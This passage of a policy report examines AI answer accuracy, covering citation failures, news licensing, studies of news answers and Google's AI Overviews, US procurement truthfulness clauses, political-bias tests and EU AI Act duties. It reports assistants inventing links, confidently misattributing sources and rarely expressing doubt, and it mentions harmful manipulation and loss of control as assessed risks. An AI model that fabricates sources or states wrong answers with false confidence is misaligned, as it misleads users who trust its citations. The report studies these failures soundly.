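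OpenAI's choice to give Wikipedia extra weight is also a documented change in training. Wikimedia's paying customers have changed how they obtain facts, at least in part. But there is no test of how much less accurate their products would be without Wikimedia's data. A developer could ask a chatbot the same questions with and without access to Wikidata and publish both scores in its system card.

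## Licensing news and requiring source attribution in AI answers

Open datasets seldom include current news, so AI products rely on news publishers for it. Unlike Wikipedia's volunteers, publishers can charge for their work, block software from collecting it, or sue. This gives them some power to ask for accurate summaries and working links as well as money. More people are also getting news from AI chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people it surveyed did so in 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), up from about 7% a year earlier.

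### How citations fail

An answer engine turns the user's question into one or more searches, fetches pages and picks out passages that seem relevant. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, and the product attaches source links to the answer's sentences. Each step can go wrong. The first two examples here come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The others come from *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article, syndicated in the Miami Herald, about the summaries above Google's search results.

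- Wrong page: asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. One of the others was a 2012 article about mumps.
- Invented link: Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced believable web addresses for pages that had never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that its readers would think it had quietly removed articles.
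- Real page that does not support the claim: Google said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when it opened in 1986. One of its three links led to a Facebook post that gave no opening date.
- Right page, wrong answer: Google linked to a list of musicians in the Classical Music Hall of Fame that included Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.
- Unreliable page: a BBC podcast host published a fake ranking of journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. A day later, Google repeated it, with him in first place.

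The last fault is hard to catch by checking citations, because the cited page does support the claim. Most readers will not check anyway. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

### What licensing deals buy

A publisher can sell several kinds of rights. Training rights let a developer use articles to build a model. Display rights let a product show summaries or excerpts in its answers, usually with a link. Display terms matter more for attribution, since a model generally cannot cite the article from which it learned a fact in training.

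| Arrangement | What the AI company may do | How it pays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp, May 2024 | Show current and archived journalism in replies, and use it to improve products | Reportedly over $250 million in five years, partly as credits for OpenAI's technology |
| Amazon and The New York Times, May 2025 | Show summaries and short excerpts, for example through Alexa, and train its own models | Reportedly $20–25 million a year |
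| Perplexity's Comet Plus, August 2025 | Use articles in answers and through AI agents | 80% of the revenue from a $5 monthly subscription, starting with a pool of $42.5 million |
| Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, February 2026 | Use content on terms that each publisher sets | According to use |
| Cloudflare's pay per crawl, on trial from July 2025 | Fetch a page | A price for each request |

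The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported both dollar figures for individual publishers. Amazon's payment is about 1% of The New York Times's yearly revenue.

The last two arrangements could help publishers that are too small to negotiate with OpenAI or Amazon. In a marketplace, a publisher posts its terms once and any participating AI company can accept them. With crawl charges, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, responds to a crawler's page request with a price and withholds the page unless the crawler agrees to pay. Before crawl charges, most publishers relied on robots.txt, a file in which they can ask crawlers to stay away but cannot force them to.

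The way a developer pays publishers affects its incentives. A flat fee costs the same no matter how often or how accurately the product cites the publisher. A crawl charge is due before the product writes an answer, so it cannot depend on the answer's quality. Payment per citation can even reward bad citations. Perplexity linked to VRT nine times but used only three of those links, so VRT would have earned three times as much as it would have for the links used.

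### Whether licensed publishers get better citations

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because the researchers chose excerpts for which Google listed the original article among its first three results.

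The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and xAI's Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles (67%) but expressed doubt only 15 times. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles than the free ones but also made more errors, because they declined less often. Links were also often bad, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

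Some of the 20 publishers had licensing deals, but these did not reliably lead to accurate attribution. Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. Perplexity Pro linked to republished copies of three of the ten articles from its partner, the Texas Tribune. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which had no deal with the company and had blocked its crawler.

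These examples show that a license does not guarantee a correct citation, but they cannot show how much difference it makes on average. With only ten excerpts per tool, a tool that gets one right could have a true success rate as high as about 45%. The researchers also ran each query only once, on products whose developers have since replaced the underlying models. A better test would follow publishers before and after they signed, and compare them with similar publishers that did not.

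### The broadcasters' study of AI assistants

The EBU and the BBC tested whether assistants could answer questions about the news, whereas the Tow Center tested whether tools could find an article. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of opinion from fact. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

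| Assistant | Answers with any significant fault | Answers with a significant sourcing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini strongly affects the totals. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant fault and about 18% had a significant sourcing fault. But the four assistants were almost equally accurate, with significant accuracy faults in 18–22% of their answers.

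Gemini's most common fault was naming a broadcaster as its source without linking to it. When asked about the Los Angeles fires, for instance, it gave "key factors, according to CBC News," but none of its five links went to CBC. The EBU found unverifiable or incorrect attributions like this in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The broadcasters may have encouraged this, because each question asked the assistant to use their material where possible. Gemini might name sources less often, and so misattribute less, when users don't make that request.

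The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, since they want regulators to make AI companies give their journalism more prominence. But they published many of the faulty answers, and some of the errors are beyond dispute. In late May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, three assistants said he was still pope, and one of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant fault fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large, but it could explain the smaller drop in accuracy faults, from 31% to 25%. The true improvement may be larger, because the first round used paid versions of at least three assistants and the second used free ones.

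The BBC published its first results in February 2025, between the two rounds, so publicity could have contributed to the improvement. But the BBC had already criticized every company whose assistant was in the comparison, and those companies were also releasing better models, so the comparison does not show that the study led to the improvement.

EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round seems to have appeared, and in July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran a narrower, more recent test using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) found that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries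 above search results did worse than the chatbots.

### Google's AI Overviews

Those summaries reach far more people than most chatbots do. At The New York Times's request, the AI startup Oumi tested how accurate Google's summaries were and whether their sources supported them. Oumi ran the test with OpenAI's SimpleQA questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

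According to Oumi, software typed each question into Google, saved the AI Overview and collected the passages its links pointed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the answer with the known correct one. A second model, which Oumi had built to detect unsupported claims, checked every statement in the overview against the cited passages.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
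| Correct overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| All overviews that were correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

The October figure in the last row is calculated from the two above it. Google's answers became more accurate but harder to verify.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own cleaned-up version. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three points of each other, which mostly answers the objection about errors. The other objection is stronger, because such hard questions are a poor guide to ordinary searches. The Miami Herald multiplied the error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That calculation assumes that the error rate holds for ordinary searches and that every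 search produces an AI Overview.

The figure for unsupported claims may be too high, because Oumi gave its model only the title, address and linked passage of each cited page. A claim supported elsewhere on the page could therefore count as unsupported. Oumi also failed a whole overview for a single unsupported detail, though the cited passages supported 67% of individual claims. It checked only a small sample of its model's judgments by hand, and it sells tools for building models of this kind. These problems make the exact level uncertain, but they do less to explain the rise between October and February, because Oumi used the same method both times.

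### What payment can and cannot achieve

The best argument for licensing is that AI products need reporting, and somebody has to pay for it. The Financial Times has said that its traffic from search fell by 25–30%, and publishers earn no advertising income when an AI answer satisfies the reader. A contract also gives a publisher someone to complain to and the option of suing for breach, which robots.txt does not.

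Critics can reply that developers are paying for access, and owe the same fee whether a summary is faithful or garbled. The evidence so far favors the critics on accuracy. The Tow Center found no reliable advantage for licensed publishers, and Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told CJR that AI companies intended to present Time's content accurately but did not commit to being right every time. Licensing can still be worthwhile if it keeps newsrooms open, because that helps maintain the supply of facts. But a funder or regulator should not count this as a change in how a developer's product handles those facts.

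Licenses may also affect whose reporting people see. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, examined how four AI tools answered news questions. According to its *Revealed*, ChatGPT used The Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers, The Telegraph in 4% and the Daily Mail in none. The deal may explain The Guardian's lead, but so may its free website. ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite the BBC. OpenAI told City AM for *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and that the company respects the BBC's choice to keep its content out.

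Blocking also hurts readers, because when reliable publishers withdraw, answer engines rely on whatever sources remain. Radio-Canada, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, found that 58% of the sources ChatGPT cited to it came from Wikipedia. In Oumi's test, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in Google's AI Overviews. According to Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says*, IPPR warned that licensing carries a risk too, since relying on licensed outlets could push aside local and smaller publishers.

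### Writing an accuracy clause

A publisher that wants more than access could make part of the fee depend on how well the product represents its work. The clause would need to settle several things:

- What counts as a fault. The toolkit that EBU published with its study calls an issue significant if it "could materially mislead the user". A contract could apply that test to each claim attributed to the publisher, including claims that name it without a link.
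- Which link is correct. It should lead to the publisher's own page, not a copy on Yahoo News, and the passage should support the claim.
- Which answers to check. An independent auditor should draw them at random from real use, with a fixed mix of subjects. Leaving sourcing aside, the broadcasters found significant faults in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of those about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake.
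- How quickly corrections take effect. If the publisher corrects an article, the product should stop repeating the old version within, say, a day.
- What happens after a failure. The developer could forfeit part of the fee, and the publisher could withdraw its content if the fault continued.

The target has to allow for sampling error. If 95% of a product's citations are sound, an audit of 400 will usually find between 93% and 97%. A contract that cut the fee for any result below 95% would penalize that product about half the time, so the parties should set the trigger lower or check more citations. They should also agree on a minimum amount of the publisher's work that the product must display. Otherwise, the easiest way to reduce faults would be to stop citing the publisher.

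Only a large publisher could negotiate all this alone. A marketplace could write a standard clause for its members and split the cost of the audits among them. Publishing the audit results would let readers and rival developers see them, whereas a confidential contract would keep them private.

### Competition authorities and Google

Bargaining is hardest with Google, because publishers depend on it for readers. A newspaper could refuse to let Google train Gemini on its articles, but the controls that kept its text out of AI Overviews also removed or shortened its ordinary search previews. Few publishers could accept that, so they had little leverage.

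Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tried to change this. In October 2025 it designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which let the CMA impose rules of conduct on the company. The first followed on June 3, 2026. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content. Google must also attribute the content properly, with clear links, and let publishers refuse to have it used for fine-tuning, according to SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* adds that Google must provide data on how users engage with material shown in its AI features.

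PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google needs nine months to let publishers opt out page by page, which would be about March 2027. Google had already announced in March 2026 that it was developing a way to opt out of AI features in search. It may have acted partly because it expected the order, but it is documented that the regulator imposed the duties. The duties cover both the product and, through the fine-tuning opt-out, model training.

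These measures may not improve answers, because a clear link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim, and an opt-out may leave Google with worse sources. The order could help accuracy most if being able to opt out lets publishers demand the kind of clause described above.

The European Commission opened its own antitrust investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content for AI answers without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse that use without losing their place in search.

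Researchers could measure the effect of the British order by checking how often the links in AI Overviews support the claims they accompany, both in Britain and in countries without the rule. They would then repeat the check after March 2027. The comparison would fail if Google introduced the same changes everywhere, so they should also record when each control became available in each country.

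## Setting truthfulness conditions in government procurement

A government can influence AI companies as a customer as well as a regulator. It can attach conditions to the commercial models it buys, or commission a tool and choose the sources, tests and launch date itself. Conditions can affect more people, because a developer that changes its main model to satisfy one large buyer changes it for all its users. Commissioning gives officials more control but mostly affects the people who use that one tool.

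### The US order and the rules that followed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
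- Ideological neutrality: a model must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Vendors can meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions or test results. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

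The order applies only to federal purchases, and its motive was openly political. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". One of the order's examples was an image generator, evidently Google's Gemini, that had changed the race or sex of historical figures.

Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the principles in memorandum M-26-04, dated December 11. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request four things when they buy a language model:

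- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the product;
- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be an ordinary inbox.

Large developers generally already had most of this, and none of it has to include an accuracy score. Google's model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did not mention hallucinations, would probably have been enough.

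An agency may also ask what the developer did in training to make answers factual, how it instructs the model to respond when information is incomplete, and what bias tests found. It may request scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and details of features that make the model cite its sources. Officials could use this evidence to judge whether a chatbot is truthful, but agencies don't have to request it.

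Vought advises agencies to make eligibility and payment conditional on meeting the requirements they choose, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum exempts national security systems, models under free open-source licenses, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

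### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, five days before that deadline. The clause went well beyond requesting documents. When a system searched for information, it would have had to give direct links and relevant excerpts. Contractors would have had to regularly check outputs, other than the answers given to government users, against verified factual sources. GSA could also have tested a system at any time without disclosing its questions or methods.

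GSA published a revised draft in June and the final wording in late September.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows both principles | Ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Neutrality | No favoring of "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example | The same, without the example | Ban on partisan or ideological judgments removed |
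| Government testing | At any time, on undisclosed questions | The same, but GSA must explain its basis for penalizing a vendor | GSA may test for truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things |
| Removal costs for the vendor | Reasonable costs, with no limit | Only after written notice, up to a limit set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

All three versions require contractors to report, within seven days of identifying it, any change that makes a model's outputs materially less truthful.

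GSA softened much of the clause in June but made the duty to follow the principles stricter, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Vendors also gained some protection. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the March draft had given them no chance to fix a fault before termination, although Trump's order had called for one.

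The June draft drew more than 75 comments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of companies that sell to the government, objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that nobody can test objectively whether a model is "neutral" or "nonpartisan". It asked GSA to use measurable criteria or an established evaluation, and to give vendors a fixed period, such as 30 or 60 days, to correct a fault. It also argued that a company that installs someone else's model should not be liable for how the developer trained it. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its own software, made a similar argument and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. BSA, a software industry group, called GSA's plan for implementing the principles infeasible.

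GSA conceded much of this. The final clause, quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will 2026), requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy. It continues "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where information is incomplete or contradictory. This is carelessly drafted, because read literally it requires the contractor, not the model, to acknowledge uncertainty. The clause also sets no required level of accuracy. GSA can now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem.

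The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, meaning GSA departed from its usual regulations without first completing formal rulemaking. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule after public comment. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to include it in a November 6 update of the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.

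### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested for political bias

OpenAI published a test of political bias, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), 11 weeks after Trump signed the order. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model graded each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political language, expressing personal opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors. Its models were close to objective on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones.

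OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 100 were political, it could be up to 1%.

Anthropic published its own test of political even-handedness in November 2025. It gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Developers have since replaced these models, but agencies could still use the method.

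Claude graded both itself and its competitors, but two of those competitors scored higher than it did, so crude favoritism seems unlikely. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on the choice of grader.

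Even if the graders agreed more closely, they could share a slant that neither detects, because they are models that learn from much the same text. Human judges are a useful check. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. But human judgments of slant do not measure accuracy, since a true statement can sound partisan.

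### Whether the order prompted these tests

The evidence that the order led to either test is weak. Anthropic's post does not mention the order, and the company had been reporting political bias for each new model since February 2025, five months before the order. OpenAI described its test as the result of months of work, building on an update from July. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes several months of feedback sessions with users and groups across the political spectrum.

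The order is also unlikely to have caused the 30% reduction in bias. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, only 15 days after Trump signed the order, so the company had very little time to change how it trained the model.

The order may have encouraged the companies to publish results that agencies were likely to request. But neither company named the order as its reason, and every large American developer had reason to want federal customers, so there is no good comparison group. The order's effect on the tests and on the models' behavior is therefore unproven. Broader political pressure could also have contributed, since Trump had already called for AI free from ideological bias in another order in January 2025, a month before Anthropic's first report.

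GSA has imposed new duties on contractors, but there is no documented case of a developer changing a model to meet them. Researchers could look for such changes by giving the same questions to models from companies that sell to the US government and models from companies that do not, such as DeepSeek. They would need to repeat the test after agencies had added the clause to more contracts.

### Who decides what is accurate

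Supporters see the conditions as ordinary quality control by a large customer. Officials who use a chatbot to research benefits or summarize evidence need it to be accurate, and an agency can ask for documents that an individual subscriber can't. Many critics accept this much. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the government should evaluate models for bias.

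McSherry worries that "ideological content" means different things to different people, so an official could use the phrase to reject a vendor over answers the administration dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks even "accuracy" and "objectivity" leave some room for this, though much less than the earlier drafts did. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to the principles, saying the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was.

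The order's wording gives critics a reason to worry. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. A truthful summary of research on whether employers treat otherwise identical job applicants differently by race might need those terms. A cautious vendor could train its model to avoid the subject, which would make the model less informative but no more accurate.

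Neutrality is also a poor substitute for accuracy when one side is wrong. Suppose two politicians give different figures for last year's unemployment rate, and official statistics support only one of them. A model that presents both figures as equally credible treats the politicians evenly but misleads the user. Anthropic's test could reward a model that wrote two equally persuasive essays, even if one relied on false claims. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, similarly argues that OpenAI's test has more to do with how ChatGPT behaves in conversation than with finding the truth.

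The government may also have less financial leverage than its size suggests. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access for $1. If the current clause applied to an order at that price, a vendor would owe at most 25 cents in removal costs. Losing federal users and the prestige they bring would hurt a vendor far more.

### Tools that governments commission

When a government commissions a tool, it can delay the launch until the answers are good enough. Britain's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the government's website. In the first pilot, in late 2023, nearly 70% of users found its answers useful, but the answers were not accurate enough for an official site. Some users also underestimated the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The agency continued testing the chatbot instead of offering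 it to everyone.

This decision was better than the one user satisfaction alone would have supported. It also shows that a government needs its own accuracy test, because people are least likely to check an answer that appears to come from an official source.

Another British tool, Consult, sorts public responses to government consultations into themes. In 2025 the Scottish Government tried it on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures, and Consult identified nearly the same themes as officials had. This is promising because the task takes officials a long time, but it doesn't show whether the tool's summary would include an important argument that only one person made. A tester could check this by adding a few unusual arguments to a set of responses and counting how many appear in the summary.

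Both tools use commercial models, and neither has been shown to change how developers build those models. A government could increase its influence by reporting a model's incorrect answers to its developer and publishing how often the next model repeats those errors.

### Writing an accuracy clause that can be tested

A procurement clause is easier to enforce fairly if the agency and vendor agree in advance on how to measure accuracy. It should specify:

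- Questions: most should come from the agency's own work, such as the rules for a benefit. The agency can also cite a public factuality test that penalizes wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance.
- Setup: the tester should use the product as staff will use it, with the same search tools and instructions, because a reseller may have changed the developer's original settings.
- Pass mark: for example, no more than 5% of answers may be wrong and at least 80% must be correct, so that a model can't pass by declining most questions.
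- Uncertainty: some questions should have no clear answer in the available evidence. The model fails these if it gives a confident answer anyway.
- Political bias: the tester can collect false claims popular on the left and on the right, and compare how often the model corrects each group. It should do the same with true claims to see whether the model wrongly disputes them. This measures bias without asking the model to treat true and false claims alike.
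- Disclosure: the agency should publish its scoring rules and some sample questions, but keep the rest private. If it penalizes a vendor, it should show the vendor the answers that failed and let an independent reviewer settle disputes.
- Correction: the vendor could have 30 days to fix a failure before a second test with new questions. The agency could suspend a dangerous system immediately, but should terminate the contract only after a second failure.
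- Updates: the vendor should report changes to the model, and the agency should repeat the test after any major change.

As with audits of citations, the agency has to allow for sampling error. On a 500-question test with a 5% error limit, a model that exactly meets the standard will make 25 errors on average. If the agency acts only when it finds at least 35 errors, it will wrongly fail that model about 3% of the time but still catch a model with a true error rate of 10% about 99% of the time.

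Publishing test results along with the model version tested would help buyers that cannot afford their own tests, such as small local governments. It would also give developers a reason to improve the model they sell to everyone, not just the version they supply to one agency.

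## Using European Union transparency and systemic-risk rules

European Union (EU) rules affect any company that offers its products in the EU, while American procurement conditions affect only companies that want federal contracts. The AI Act, for example, covers providers wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Three EU laws bear on what chatbots tell people. The AI Act regulates AI models and products. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services and places extra duties on the largest platforms and search engines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the use of personal data. None sets a general accuracy standard for chatbots.

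### Duties in force in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of them, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and deception by AI | February 2, 2025 | None |
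| Documentation for general-purpose models, and safety duties for the largest | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market) | None |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 | None |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 for new systems, December 2, 2026 for older ones | Four extra months for older systems |
| Accuracy and other duties for high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type | Delay of 16 or 12 months |
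| DSA risk assessment for ChatGPT | January 2027 | Not an AI Act duty |

The law firm Cooley notes that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, could enforce the Act only from August 2, 2026. Four months is too short to judge how well enforcement works. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine for breaching the rules on transparency or general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

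### What the AI Act requires of chatbot developers

Article 50 requires chatbot developers to tell users that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) sets out the deadlines for both duties. According to Cobalt, another law firm, the Commission has published guidelines to help companies comply, and there is a voluntary code on marking. People who publish AI-written text to inform the public must also disclose that an AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

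These duties help readers learn where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. A chatbot will mark a wrong birthday the same way as a right one. Marking could still improve accuracy indirectly, because developers could use the marks to keep unreviewed AI text out of their training data. Marks would work better for images than for text, since rewording a passage can remove its mark.

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, including its evaluation results. It must give this documentation to the AI Office on request and share some of the information with companies that build on the model. The public gets only a summary of the training content. A developer could therefore comply while disclosing its hallucination rate only to regulators.

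The Act places further duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce any serious risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act's explicit accuracy requirement, in Article 15, covers only high-risk systems. They must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. The Act's list also includes tools that help courts research facts and law. From December 2027, a research tool sold to judges will have to meet the accuracy requirement, but an ordinary chatbot answering the same legal question for a member of the public will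 not.

The ban on manipulation covers ordinary chatbots, but only when they use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A hallucinated date would not qualify, and everyday flattery rarely would.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so independent experts drafted a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it.

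The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, Euronews (2025) reported. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either. Companies that do not sign must still demonstrate by other means that they comply with the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code.

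Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the safety chapter, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Developers must decide in advance how much of this risk is acceptable, test the model and report the results to the AI Office.

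This is the part of the Code closest to epistemic empowerment, but it targets deliberate campaigns. A chatbot that mostly raises arguments for what each user already thinks could affect far more people without anyone intending it. The Code lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits developers should consider when looking for other risks, but it sets no limit on hallucination.

Signatories send their full safety reports to the AI Office and need to publish summaries only where this helps manage the risks. Google has published a good deal anyway, including a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon that covers the same kinds of risk as the Code, among them manipulation. Google added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out.

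Unless Google names the Code as its reason, the evidence does not show that the Code affected its testing. The timing fits, but Google had already been researching manipulation for some time. OpenAI does not offer a clear comparison either, because three months before the Code appeared it removed persuasion from the risks its own framework tracks, and it then signed the same chapter as Google.

The EU's documentation duties have not clearly made developers more open with the public. Companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored in both 2024 and 2025 did no better on average in 2025, four months after the duties began, though the Index had also become stricter.

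### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess their services' risks to society every year, reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. According to Search Engine Journal, fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue, twice the AI Act's 3%.

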